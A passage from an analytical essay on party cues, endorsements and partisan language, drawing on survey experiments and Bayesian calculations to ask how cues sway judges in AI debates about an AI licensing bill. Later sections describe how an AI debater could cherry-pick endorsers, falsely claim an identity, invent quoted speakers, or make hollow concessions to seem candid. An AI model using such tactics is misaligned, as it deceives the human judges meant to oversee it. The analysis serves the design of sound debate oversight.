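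This account fits Cohen's suggestion that people use a party's position to infer what a policy means, but the experiments don't prove it. Many arguments also describe the policy they attack, and a single text could both move average opinion and weaken the cue. The messages in the 2021 survey may have weakened the leader cues, but by too little for the researchers to detect.

### Balanced arguments and close verdicts

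A debate transcript should contain both description and argument. Describing what a licence would involve may weaken a party cue, because it leaves the judge less to guess. But the debaters argue for opposite sides. In the last row of the table, their arguments cancel out and the party's position still moves support by 10 points, even though the judge has read and understood a lot of material and taken it seriously.

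The danger is greater when the judge must choose a winner. A judge who is already almost certain will rarely change the verdict because of an endorsement, while a judge who is evenly divided might. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the probability that a judge votes for the debater who favours licensing is

1 / (1 + e^−(a + c)),

where *a* is the net strength of the arguments in that debater's favour and *c* is the push from a party cue. Let *c* be 0.5 when the debater mentions a party the judge likes, and 0 otherwise. If the arguments are exactly balanced, so that *a* is 0, the cue raises the chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If the arguments strongly favour licensing and *a* is 3, the cue raises it only from 95% to 97%.

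The judge gives the party the same weight in both debates, but the cue makes a difference of 12 percentage points in the close debate and 2 in the lopsided one.

If lies are harder to defend than to refute, the debater defending the truth should have an advantage on a question with a known answer, and better debaters would widen the gap in strength between the two sides' arguments. There is no such assurance in a debate over the licensing bill, because part of the disagreement is about how much innovation to give up for safety. As both debaters improve, each may learn to answer the other's best points, leaving the judge evenly divided. More capable debaters could therefore make the verdict more sensitive to a cue, even if they also gave the judge much better information.

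The Medicaid article in Bullock's study is a reasonable stand-in for an AI debate, since it contained detailed information and arguments from both sides. The study shows that a party cue can still influence readers who have all of this. But the politicians in the article made short statements and never answered one another, and Bullock didn't compare close debates with lopsided ones.

An older experiment more directly hints that competition matters. Ellen Riggle and colleagues (1992) asked students to evaluate political candidates based on each candidate's party and voting record. According to Bullock, when students read about a single candidate, changing the party moved approval by 3% of the scale, while changing the voting record moved it by 23%. When they read about two competing candidates, changing the parties moved approval by 10%, while changing the voting records moved it by only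 1% or 2%.

Adding a rival made party more important and substance much less so, which is what a sceptic of political debate would fear. However, the students were judging candidates rather than policies, and a candidate's party helps to predict how they will act on issues the voting record doesn't cover. The students also saw only one line about each of six policies, far less than a debate would provide. The experiment is a good reason to test debates for the same effect, but it gives little basis for predicting how large that effect would be.

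Such a test could use judges from both parties. *Endorsements vs. information* compared ways of encouraging vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Partisan endorsements often made people less willing to be vaccinated, and an endorsement from Trump split them by party. Expert guidance and non-partisan information often raised willingness and rarely caused a partisan split. If AI debates follow the same pattern, strong arguments should move Democratic and Republican judges in the same direction, while a party cue should move them apart. An experimenter could first run debates without party labels to find the ones that divide judges evenly, then add the labels and measure how far Democratic and Republican judges move apart. The model above predicts the largest separation in debates that were close without the labels.

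An opposing debater can also attack the cue itself. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when they also read information implying that lobbyists or campaign donors were behind its position. A debater could try this against the senators who oppose licensing, perhaps by listing the AI companies that had donated to them. If the list is accurate, it gives the judge a good reason to trust the endorsement less. But debaters have a limited number of statements, and using one on the senators' donors leaves one fewer for explaining what a licence would do.

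## When following an endorsement is a sound shortcut

The senators' endorsement is sometimes a good guide to the bill. A judge who knows little about licensing AI models may do better by following people who know more and want the same things than by guessing at the bill's effects. A debater who lists the senators' donors is trying to convince the judge that their endorsement is a poor guide.

In a debate, however, a debater chooses which endorsement the judge hears about. An endorsement from a reliable source becomes weak evidence when the debater had several sources to choose from, and a judge who overlooks this will be too confident.

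### California's insurance initiatives

In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival proposals about car insurance and the lawyers who handle claims. The insurance industry backed two of them, and trial lawyers, a dissident insurer and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader each backed one. The industry's $60 million campaign was the most expensive in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. In a poll in the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988), 81% of people said the television commercials had made the issues more confusing, and only 15% said they had helped.

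In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked voters what the proposals would do and where the insurance industry stood on them. Badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. Their support for Nader's proposal was within 1 percentage point of support among voters who knew both its contents and the industry's position. For badly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position, the gap was 49 points.

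Voters could use this shortcut without trusting the insurers. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could assume that the insurers wanted the opposite and vote for whatever they opposed.

The well-informed voters also knew the industry's position, which weakens the comparison. On one proposal, they differed by 26 points from voters who understood the proposals but didn't know where the industry stood. The close match may therefore show how strongly the shortcut influenced both groups, rather than how people would vote if they understood everything.

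Lupia also measured knowledge generously, giving people credit for leaving wrong options blank. If the same answers are scored more strictly, the largest gap between well-informed voters and badly informed voters who had the shortcut grows from about 2 points to 8. Badly informed voters with the shortcut still resemble the well-informed much more closely than those without it do.

### What a listener needs to know about a speaker

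Lupia and Mathew McCubbins developed a general theory of such shortcuts in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). A listener can learn from a speaker who knows more about the choice and has similar interests in the outcome. The listener also has to judge both correctly, because a speaker who only appears to share the listener's interests can mislead.

When an endorser's interests conflict with a voter's, institutions can still give the voter some reason to trust the endorser. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins mention penalties for lying, credible ways to verify a claim, and disclosure of what each group spends on a campaign. Disclosure helps because a group that spends millions to defeat a measure probably cares a great deal about the result.

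In a debate, the opponent can expose a debater who misreports the senators' position. But the risk of exposure gives the senators no reason to study the licensing bill, and a debater can accurately quote a senator who has never read it.

Listeners seem to care whether an endorser knows the subject. Ozer (2020), in *Well, you're the expert*, reports that signals of a source's expertise help reduce partisan bias. An opponent could therefore usefully ask what the senators know about testing AI models, even if everyone agrees on how they voted.

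### Voting well and voting like the well-informed

The political scientists James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk (2000) were unconvinced by the case for shortcuts. They argued that supporters had to show that most citizens routinely use a particular shortcut in a particular situation, and that using it leads to reasonable decisions. They did not think it was enough for citizens to resemble better-informed voters, because "even the relatively well informed fall short of being well informed".

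Burnett and colleagues instead judged voters by whether they voted in line with their own preferences. In 2008 they ran an exit poll in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Interviewers asked voters whether they wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills and, several minutes later, how they had voted. They also tested whether voters knew that the measure required 50% renewable electricity, that it set no limit on bill increases, and that the power companies opposed it.

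As in Lupia's study, people who knew the companies' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But neither group voted in line with its preferences more reliably than people who knew none of the three things. About 26% of voters went against their stated preference, and most of them supported renewable energy but voted no.

The result is a reason not to assume that a shortcut helps, but it isn't strong evidence that shortcuts are useless. Only 2.4% of voters answered all three knowledge questions correctly, so the estimates for the best-informed group are very imprecise. Some people may have relied on the companies' position and forgotten it by the time they left. Others may have liked renewable energy but thought this was a bad way to get it, so their "no" votes would not have been mistakes.

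### Whether people weigh cues by what they predict

A party label is a useful shortcut only if people can tell when it is informative. Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023) tested this in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* with a task that had correct answers. They described six anonymous members of the House of Representatives and asked people to guess how each had voted on five well-known bills. Every description gave the member's party, and some added details that were almost useless for predicting these votes, such as gender, religion or military service.

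Four of the bills divided the parties, and the fifth had support from both. Someone who assumed that members followed their party on the first four and that everyone supported the fifth would have got all 30 answers right.

A sample of 408 people recruited online got 60% right, where guessing would have given about 50%. Those who followed politics most closely did hardly better, at 62%. A group of 72 state legislators got 86% right. Both groups rated party as the most useful detail, but the public found the others fairly useful too, while the legislators considered them nearly worthless. Even so, the other details distracted the legislators, who got 95% right when they saw only the party and 80% when they saw all seven details.

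These legislators were probably unusually interested in the task, since about 7,000 others didn't take part. The task also required people to know which party had supported each bill, whereas a debater would tell them. The public's low score may therefore reflect missing knowledge more than poor judgment about which cues matter. Bergan and colleagues also cite a more favorable finding about the public. Fortunato and Stevenson (2019) found that people rightly rely on party more when predicting the positions of loyal members than those of mavericks.

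The experiment also complicates Tappin and McKay's finding that policy information weakens a party cue. Relying less on party helps if the information is relevant and the judge had been relying on party too much. But if the party is a reliable guide and the extra details are irrelevant, the judge will make more mistakes.

### Following the party out of loyalty

Some voters may follow their party to express support for it rather than to work out which policy is better, much as a fan defends a referee's decision that favours the home team. How often the party is right may matter very little to them.

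Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2020), in *Understanding partisan cue receptivity*, tested two explanations for why people follow party cues in a series of survey experiments. One is that thinking about policy is hard, which predicts that people with the fewest cognitive resources will follow cues most. Bakker and colleagues found no support for this prediction. The other is that people follow cues to express loyalty, which predicts that the strongest followers will be committed partisans with plenty of cognitive resources, who can use their reasoning to defend their side. The evidence for this was mixed and varied with the study, the measure of cognitive resources and the cues being compared.

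People can be clever and still know nothing about a particular bill, so these results don't rule out another kind of shortcut, in which people use the party's position to fill gaps in their knowledge. Tappin and McKay's finding about policy information fits this explanation. The same person could also follow the party out of both loyalty and ignorance.

Robison's experiments on lobbyists and campaign donors help separate the two explanations. If people follow their party out of loyalty, they should dismiss a claim that special interests had influenced it. If they use the party as a shortcut, they should trust it less, but their reaction should also depend on which special interest was involved. For instance, a Democrat who trusts labour unions might be reassured to learn that unions had lobbied for a tax proposal.

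In Robison's first three experiments, people's support for a policy was about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale when they learned that their party backed it. Adding the claim about lobbying or donations roughly halved this effect. It made little difference who the lobbyist was. Democrats followed their party less even when unions had influenced it, and Republicans followed theirs less even when companies had.

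In the third experiment, people who read about the lobbying supported the tax change less, even though they expected nearly the same benefits from it. Robison suggests that they objected to being taken advantage of, whatever the policy's merits. A fourth experiment, during the 2020 presidential campaign, found no significant reduction, but the effect was still about half as large when he combined all four experiments.

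These results are evidence against unconditional loyalty, but they don't show that people discount endorsements by the right amount. A union member may have good reason to like a bill that unions lobbied for. If that member is judging a debate, an opposing debater who mentions the lobbying could make them trust a useful endorsement too little.

### The weight of one endorsement

Bayes' rule specifies how far an endorsement should move a judge who is trying to be accurate. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an endorser backs 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is

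0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The rule multiplies the judge's prior odds by this number. A judge who starts out thinking the policy is 50% likely to be good has prior odds of 1 to 1. After the endorsement, the odds are 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

An endorser who backs 80% of good policies and 80% of bad ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge should ignore the endorsement. The same reasoning explains how California's drivers could learn from insurers they distrusted. If insurers oppose 80% of the proposals that would help drivers and 20% of those that would harm them, their opposition is evidence that a proposal would help drivers, with a likelihood ratio of 4.

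### Choosing from five endorsers

Now suppose a debater can choose from five endorsers, each as reliable as the one above, who make up their minds independently. The debater looks for one who backs the policy and cites that person. A bad policy fails to attract any of the five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the debater can find a supporter 67% of the time. For a good policy, the debater can find one more than 99.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the citation is therefore

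(1 − 0.2⁵) / (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 1.5,

which raises the judge's probability from 50% to only about 60%. A judge who treats the endorser as the only one the debater could have cited will arrive at 80%. The endorsement is real and the debater has quoted it accurately, but the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The problem gets worse as the debater's choice widens:

| Endorsers to choose from | Chance of finding a supporter for a bad policy | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the policy is good |
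|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

A debater with 20 potential endorsers to choose from can nearly always find one who supports their position, so citing that endorsement provides almost no evidence that the position is right. The United States Senate, with 100 members, gives a debater even more endorsers to choose from.

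Political campaigns already exploit this kind of choice. California voters receive slate mailers, which recommend how to vote on a list of candidates and measures. Burnett and colleagues describe the legal scholar Daniel Lowenstein's concern that consultants working for wealthy interests can use the mailers to manipulate voters who rely on such cues. An AI debater could search every public statement about a bill and pick the endorser most likely to impress a particular judge.

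The judge might also learn from which supporter the debater cites. Suppose the judge knows that the debater always cites the most prominent supporter available. If the debater cites the least prominent of the five, the other four must have declined. The likelihood ratio is then 1/64, and the probability that the policy is good falls below 2%.

### Endorsers who follow one another

The calculation changes if the endorsers don't decide independently. If all five senators always follow their party's leadership, they either all back a policy or all refuse. The debater then gains nothing by choosing which senator to cite, and citing any one of them has a ratio of 4. If the senators decide together half the time and independently the other half, the ratio is about 2.1 and the judge should end up at 67%.

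A united party creates the opposite problem when the debater lists every endorsement. Five senators who always vote together provide no more evidence than one of them, so the judge should be only 80% certain. If the five endorsements were independent, their combined ratio would be 4⁵, or 1,024, and the judge could be more than 99.9% certain.

Support from outside the party can add more information. *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024) reports that people treat unexpected backing from the other party as a sign of a good policy.

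### An opponent who reports the missing endorsers

An opponent has good reason to mention the potential endorsers who declined. If the five are independent and the opponent shows that the other four considered the policy and refused to back it, the judge's probability falls from 60% to below 2%. If three of the five support it, the two refusals cancel two of the endorsements, and the judge's probability should be 80%.

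A full count is much more useful than a single endorsement. If half of all policies are good, a judge who hears all five positions and follows the majority will be right 94% of the time. That falls to 66% if the judge hears only whether the debater can find a supporter, and accepts the policy whenever there is one.

But the opponent has to report the whole count. If each debater names one endorser for their own side and says nothing about the rest, the judge learns only that the five are divided. That is equally likely for a good policy and a bad one, so the judge should go back to 50%.

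A senator who has never looked at the licensing bill hasn't rejected it, so an opponent who counts the senator's silence as opposition also misleads the judge. If debaters can't find out why an endorser is missing, the judge can't make the full correction.

### Endorsements on questions of value

The calculation also assumes that a policy is either good or bad, an assumption that suits a forecast better than a disagreement about how much innovation to give up for safety.

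A judge can still use the calculation by counting a policy as good if they would favour it after learning its effects. The likelihood ratio then depends on the judge. Suppose a software industry association backs 80% of the policies one judge would favour and 20% of those the judge would reject. For another judge with opposite priorities, the two rates may be reversed. If both judges start out 50% confident that a policy is good, the association's endorsement should raise the first judge's confidence to 80% and lower the second's to 20%.

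Both judges reasoned correctly, even though the same cue led them to diverge. Each learned whether someone with similar interests supports the policy, and nothing about how much safety is worth. An experimenter who sees Democratic and Republican judges diverge after a party cue therefore can't conclude from the divergence alone that either group is biased.

It is also hard to know how reliable an endorser is on such questions. Nobody can count the good policies a party has backed when people disagree about which ones were good. A judge can only check how often they agreed with the party, and that record is misleading if the judge's opinions came from the party. Cohen's students followed party endorsements while believing they had judged the policies for themselves. Someone who did this on every issue would remember the party as always having been right.

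## Messengers who share the audience's identity or speak against their own side

A judge who can't tell how often a party has been right can still notice when one of its members departs from its usual position. If a Republican senator who usually votes against regulation supports a bill to license AI models, a Republican judge has two reasons to take notice. They belong to the same party, so the judge may trust the senator's motives. The senator is also an unlikely messenger, someone who argues against the position expected of their own side, which suggests that something about the bill convinced the senator.

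A Democratic judge doesn't share the Republican senator's party but can still find the endorsement surprising, so comparing Republican and Democratic judges helps separate trust in one's own group from the extra credibility of an unexpected position.

### What a surprising endorsement is worth

Suppose one senator habitually supports regulation, and backs 90% of good bills and 60% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio of this senator's support is

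0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

Another senator habitually opposes regulation, and backs 30% of good bills and 3% of bad ones. This senator's support has a likelihood ratio of

0.3 / 0.03 = 10.

A judge who starts 50% confident that the bill is good should be 60% confident after hearing that the supporter backs it, or 91% confident after hearing that the opponent backs it.

The supporter and the opponent are about equally good judges of bills overall. If half of all bills are good, the supporter takes the right side 65% of the time and the opponent about 64%. The opponent's rare endorsement is informative because the opponent almost never backs a bad bill. If the opponent backed 20% of bad bills, perhaps to please a donor or settle a quarrel with party leaders, the ratio would be only 1.5.

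The table shows how confident a judge should be after learning either senator's position, assuming that both senators take a side on every bill.

| Senator's position | Judge starts at 30% | Judge starts at 50% | Judge starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual supporter backs the bill | 39% | 60% | 78% |
| Habitual supporter opposes it | 10% | 20% | 37% |
| Habitual opponent backs it | 81% | 91% | 96% |
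| Habitual opponent opposes it | 24% | 42% | 63% |

Each judge has more to gain from consulting the senator who shares their leaning, because only that senator can change their verdict. This is the habitual opponent for a judge who starts at 30% and is inclined to reject the bill, and the habitual supporter for a judge who starts at 70% and is inclined to accept it.

In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker should, under certain reasonable circumstances, prefer sources on their own side. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that neutral advice would not reveal. A Republican may therefore have a good reason, unrelated to loyalty, to listen mainly to Republican senators.

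However, a like-minded adviser may know less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead.

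### Republicans who contradict Republican claims

In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health reforms spread a false rumour that elderly patients would have to discuss options such as euthanasia with government officials. Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, called the officials a "death panel". Adam Berinsky tested ways of correcting the rumour in a survey of 1,701 American adults in May 2010, two months after Congress passed the reforms.

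In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015), a control group read no story, and a second group read quotations from politicians spreading the rumour. A third group read those quotations and a non-partisan correction, with statements from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The last two groups read all of this and a rebuttal, which came from a Republican senator, John Isakson, for one group and a Democratic representative, Earl Blumenauer, for the other. Both men had helped draft the provisions that the rumour misrepresented, so they were similarly well placed to know what the law said.

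These percentages of each group rejected the rumour:

| What people read | All respondents | Attentive respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% |
| The same, with the Republican's rebuttal | 58% | 69% |
| The same, with the Democrat's rebuttal | 54% | 60% |

The attentive respondents had passed two checks that they were following the survey's instructions. Berinsky focused on them because the stories differed only in a quotation at the end, which a careless reader could miss.

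Among these people, the Republican's rebuttal did best, but the evidence is weaker than the 9-point gap suggests. Its difference from the Democrat's rebuttal was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), and its difference from the non-partisan correction was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). Among all respondents, the three corrections did about equally well.

Berinsky also found that the Republican's rebuttal worked best among both Democrats and Republicans, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions. If people simply trusted their own party more, Democrats should have found Blumenauer more convincing. The two men's words differed, but the 1,354 people in Berinsky's follow-up study considered the quotations equally strong.

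The corrections lost much of their effect within a week. Isakson's correction was still the most effective, but the share of its readers who rejected the rumour had fallen by about 10 percentage points. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

Research on climate change gives clearer support for using messengers who speak against their own side. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, ran a pilot experiment with 970 people and a larger one with 1,338. Participants read an article in which a Republican politician denied or challenged the scientific consensus. Some then read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

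*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports that Republicans and independents responded most when a Republican corrected an article about climate change. That correction increased their belief that climate change is serious by up to 15% more than the same facts from a scientist. Democrats also agreed more with climate science when the correction came from a Republican than when it came from a Democrat.

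Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who break with their party on climate change are persuasive because they rarely do so and may suffer politically for it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his 2010 primary after advocating action on climate change.

The misinformation in the experiment was a Republican's denial, so a correction from another Republican also showed that the party was divided. Participants may have responded to this weaker party cue as well as to the corrector's credibility. A test without the original denial could separate the two effects.

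Partisan corrections do not always help much. Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) report weaker results in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*.

### Messengers from the audience's own group

A messenger can also persuade people by telling them what their own group wants. Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans*, showed unvaccinated Republicans either a neutral message or an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines by Republican or Democratic leaders. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one and 5.7% higher than those who saw the neutral message.

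A statistical analysis linked this difference to how much participants thought Republican politicians would want them to get vaccinated. Group membership could explain this link, but people who had already decided to get vaccinated might also have become more willing to believe that their leaders approved.

Donald Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines combined both effects, because his supporters trusted him and many Republican leaders had played down the pandemic. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 387 unvaccinated participants a video of Trump supporting the vaccine. These viewers were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to be vaccinated.

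The evidence that Trump changed behaviour is less certain. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, made a 27-second advertisement from his Fox News interviews and showed it on YouTube 11.6 million times. They randomly assigned counties to receive the advertisement or not, then compared vaccination records. They estimated 103 extra vaccinations in the average county that received it, but couldn't rule out chance (one-tailed p = 0.097). The evidence was weaker still when they measured vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight.

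The advertisement seemed to work better in counties with less support for Trump, though all the counties leaned towards him. If trust in Trump fully explained the effect, the counties that supported him most should have responded more. But those counties may also have had more people who had firmly decided against vaccination.

Another field experiment used messengers with several kinds of group identity. *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, tested online videos shown for a month in 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, according to The Journalist's Resource. The speakers were Inglis; Ron Keys, a retired air force general; Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of the Niskanen Center. Keys, for example, said that rising seas were affecting at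 least 19 military bases.

Goldberg and colleagues randomly chose which postcodes would receive the videos, then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in those postcodes. Among Republicans, 40% of those in the chosen postcodes said global warming was real, compared with 33% elsewhere. Republicans in the chosen postcodes were also more likely to think humans caused it (29% compared with 19%) and to expect it to harm future generations (41% compared with 25%).

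These are large differences for an advertising campaign, but the comparison group saw no videos, so the experiment can't show how much depended on the speakers. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* explains that the approach relies on matching both the message and the messenger to the audience's values. An environmental activist talking about military bases might have achieved some of the same effect.

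The results for Democrats also suggest that the videos persuaded people partly through ordinary information. Democrats' belief that global warming is real was 6 points higher in the video group, and their belief that humans cause it was 9 points higher. The researchers had chosen the speakers to appeal to Republicans, but Republicans gained only slightly more, at 7 and 10 points.

### Endorsements that lower support

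*Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans* also reports that Republicans who saw Democratic leaders endorse the vaccine were less willing to encourage others to get it than those who saw the neutral message.

*Endorsements vs. information* found larger backlashes in ten experiments with 85,191 people between 2020 and 2022. The table shows some of the average effects in percentage points. The early endorsement experiment included everyone, but the 2021 one included only people who were still unvaccinated, so the figures can't be used to rank the messages.

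| Message | Date | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses the vaccine | October 2020 | Intends to get vaccinated | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, endorses it | October 2020 | Intends to get vaccinated | +5.5 |
| Joe Biden endorses it | Spring 2021 | Intends to get vaccinated | −9.7 |
| Barack Obama endorses it | Spring 2021 | Intends to get vaccinated | −10.9 |
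| Public health agency's advice on masks | June 2021 | Supports the advice | +6.0 |
| Information about a winter surge and boosters | Autumn 2022 | Intends to get a booster | +8.3 |

Trump's endorsement in 2020 raised intentions to get vaccinated among strong Republicans and lowered them among Democrats. The survey asked about a vaccine that would be available within weeks, shortly before a presidential election, so voters might well have expected him to support it. His endorsement therefore offered Democrats little evidence that the vaccine was safe.

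However, an expected endorsement should have little effect, so something else must explain why opinion moved the other way. In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) argue that such reversals can be rational. (This Cohen is a computer scientist, not the psychologist who studied welfare policies.) In their model, negative information about a candidate can strengthen a rational voter's good opinion of that candidate. A suspicious voter may go against a biased speaker's advice, much as California's drivers could go against the insurers' advice.

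Distrust of the other party doesn't fully explain the results from 2021, because endorsements from Biden and Obama also lowered unvaccinated Democrats' intentions to get vaccinated. *Endorsements vs. information* suggests that Democrats who had avoided the vaccine until then may have had weak ties to their party, or that people may have thought a vaccine that needed endorsements had something wrong with it.

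Among Berinsky's attentive respondents, 48% supported the health reforms after reading the Republican's rebuttal of the false rumour, compared with 37% after reading the Democrat's. Support was 42% among those who read the rumour without a correction, so the Democrat's rebuttal may have reduced support, but that difference was not statistically significant and didn't appear among Republicans.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the success of Republican endorsements in the other vaccine studies. Trump's endorsement produced no average increase in the spring of 2021 either. Presentation may partly explain the disagreement, since *Endorsements vs. information* only named Trump as an endorser, while Robertson and colleagues let people hear him make the case. But *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites other work in which his endorsement did not change Republicans'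 intentions.

Information and official guidance rarely divided people by party, but they didn't always work. The public health agency's advice on masks had an effect of only 1.5 points in September 2021, and details about a more contagious variant made no significant difference to people who were still unvaccinated.

The mask experiment also changed only a few words, telling people which option the agency recommended. Its success suggests that a nonpartisan source can persuade people without dividing them. It doesn't show that people ignore sources, because the agency's recommendation is a kind of endorsement.

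Being an expert may not be enough, though. Case, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19*, surveyed 4,686 people and found no difference between advice from experts and non-experts. A mistake in the wording left only two usable comparisons, including one of advice about isolating at home from a physician and from a recovering patient.

### Quoting an identity and claiming one

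An AI debater has no party to share with a judge or to break from, but it can quote people who have one. Participants in these experiments only read quotations or watched clips that researchers had selected, so a debater could reproduce the methods quite closely.

A quotation can provide real evidence even though the debater risks nothing by repeating it, because the person quoted may have taken a risk by saying it. A senator who supported the licensing bill, for example, may have angered voters before the debate began. The evidence is weaker when the debater can choose whom to cite. If it can search 50 habitual opponents of regulation who decide independently, the likelihood ratio of finding one who backs the bill falls from 10 to about 1.3.

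An opposing debater can also question whether the messenger is really an unlikely one. Isakson was defending provisions he had helped write. A senator about to retire has no primary election to fear. If these circumstances mean the senator would back 15% of bad bills instead of 3%, the ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the judge's confidence should fall from 91% to 67%.

An AI debater can claim an identity it doesn't have. Suppose it writes, "As a conservative who normally opposes regulation, I support this licence." No conservative has changed their mind, and the debater can write the same sentence whether the licence is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's estimate shouldn't change. A judge who believes the sentence may still move from 50% to 91% confidence that the licence is good.

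A false claim of membership also misleads a judge who relies on shared interests rather than surprise. A farmer may reasonably trust another farmer because the same law will affect them both. An AI debater that writes "we farmers" will not be affected by the law and is rewarded for winning the verdict.

The other debater can check a quotation against the public record, but has no record to check for an invented speaker. AI accounts have already posed as members of social groups in online arguments. A debater could also quote an invented person, such as an unnamed Republican mechanic from Ohio. The judge should give the quotation no more weight than a debater's false claim about itself, unless someone can establish that the mechanic exists and said it.

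A debater can, however, speak against its own side. If it is arguing for the licence and concedes that small firms could not afford one, it risks losing votes, so a judge could reasonably take the concession as a sign that the point is true. But if judges reward apparent candour, a debater may gain more from the concession than it loses. It could then learn to concede points that don't affect the verdict, and these concessions would be no better evidence of honesty than a claim to be a conservative.

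## Partisan vocabulary and coded language

A debater can sound like a conservative without claiming to be one. The federal government may tax the property a rich American leaves at death. Democrats tend to call this the "estate tax" and Republicans the "death tax", so either name hints at the speaker's party. According to the American Economic Association's *Does slanted language affect public opinion?*, Democrats also say "gun safety" and "undocumented immigrants" where Republicans say "gun control" and "illegal immigrants".

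The name a speaker uses for the tax could sway a judge in two ways. It may suggest which side the speaker belongs to, or it may make the tax sound worse, whoever is speaking. Researchers know much more about how well words reveal a speaker's party than about whether they persuade anyone.

### Guessing a party from one phrase

In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy measured how easily a listener could tell a US Congress member's party from their speech. They counted two-word phrases in speeches from 1873 to 2016, leaving out procedural language and very common words. Their data contained 508,352 different phrases, which 7,732 speakers used a total of 287 million times.

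Suppose a listener starts out thinking that a speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat, then hears a single phrase, *j*. If the phrase makes up a share *rⱼ* of everything Republicans say and *dⱼ* of everything Democrats say, the probability that the speaker is a Republican is

ρⱼ = rⱼ / (rⱼ + dⱼ).

Partisanship, π, is the probability that the listener will on average give to the speaker's true party:

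π = ½ Σ rⱼρⱼ + ½ Σ dⱼ(1 − ρⱼ),

where each sum covers every phrase. If the parties speak identically, π is 0.5. If they have no phrases in common, it is 1.

If a language had only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax", Republicans might choose the first 60% of the time and Democrats 40% of the time. A listener would then give the speaker's true party a probability of 60% after hearing that party's phrase and 40% after hearing the other. The average of these probabilities, π, is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Gentzkow and colleagues describe π as the chance of guessing the party correctly, which is true if the listener guesses each party with the probability they give it. A listener who always guessed the more likely party would be right 60% of the time.

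Calculating π directly from the shares in the record makes speech look far more partisan than it is, because many phrases are rare and one party may use a rare phrase more often by chance. Suppose the parties spoke identically and every phrase occurred twice. About half the phrases would come from the same party both times and look perfectly partisan. The calculation would give a π of about 0.75, when the true value is 0.5.

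Gentzkow and colleagues corrected this bias in two ways. In the first, they judged each speaker's phrases only by how everyone else had used them, so that a speaker's chance habits couldn't count as evidence about that speaker. In the second, which they preferred, they treated a phrase as neutral unless the record contained enough evidence of a party difference. To check both methods, they assigned speakers to parties at random, which should give an estimate of about 0.5. The corrected estimates were close to that value, while the uncorrected ones were far from it.

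After an average one-minute speech in 1873–75, containing about 33 of these phrases, the listener would on average give the speaker's true party a probability of 0.54. The figure was still only 0.57 in 1989–90, but it reached 0.73 by 2007–09. Without the correction, recent speech looks no more partisan than past speech.

The sharp rise began with the 1994 election, when Newt Gingrich led the Republicans to victory with a programme called the Contract with America. The consultant Frank Luntz helped write it, using focus groups whose members turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. Gentzkow and colleagues think this new attention to wording is a likely cause of the rise, though they can't prove it. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same subject rather than raising different subjects.

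The table shows some partisan phrases from 2015–16, with their estimated uses per 100,000 phrases. The likelihood ratios follow from these rounded figures.

| Phrase | Republicans | Democrats | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gun violence" | 3 | 74 | 25 for a Democrat |
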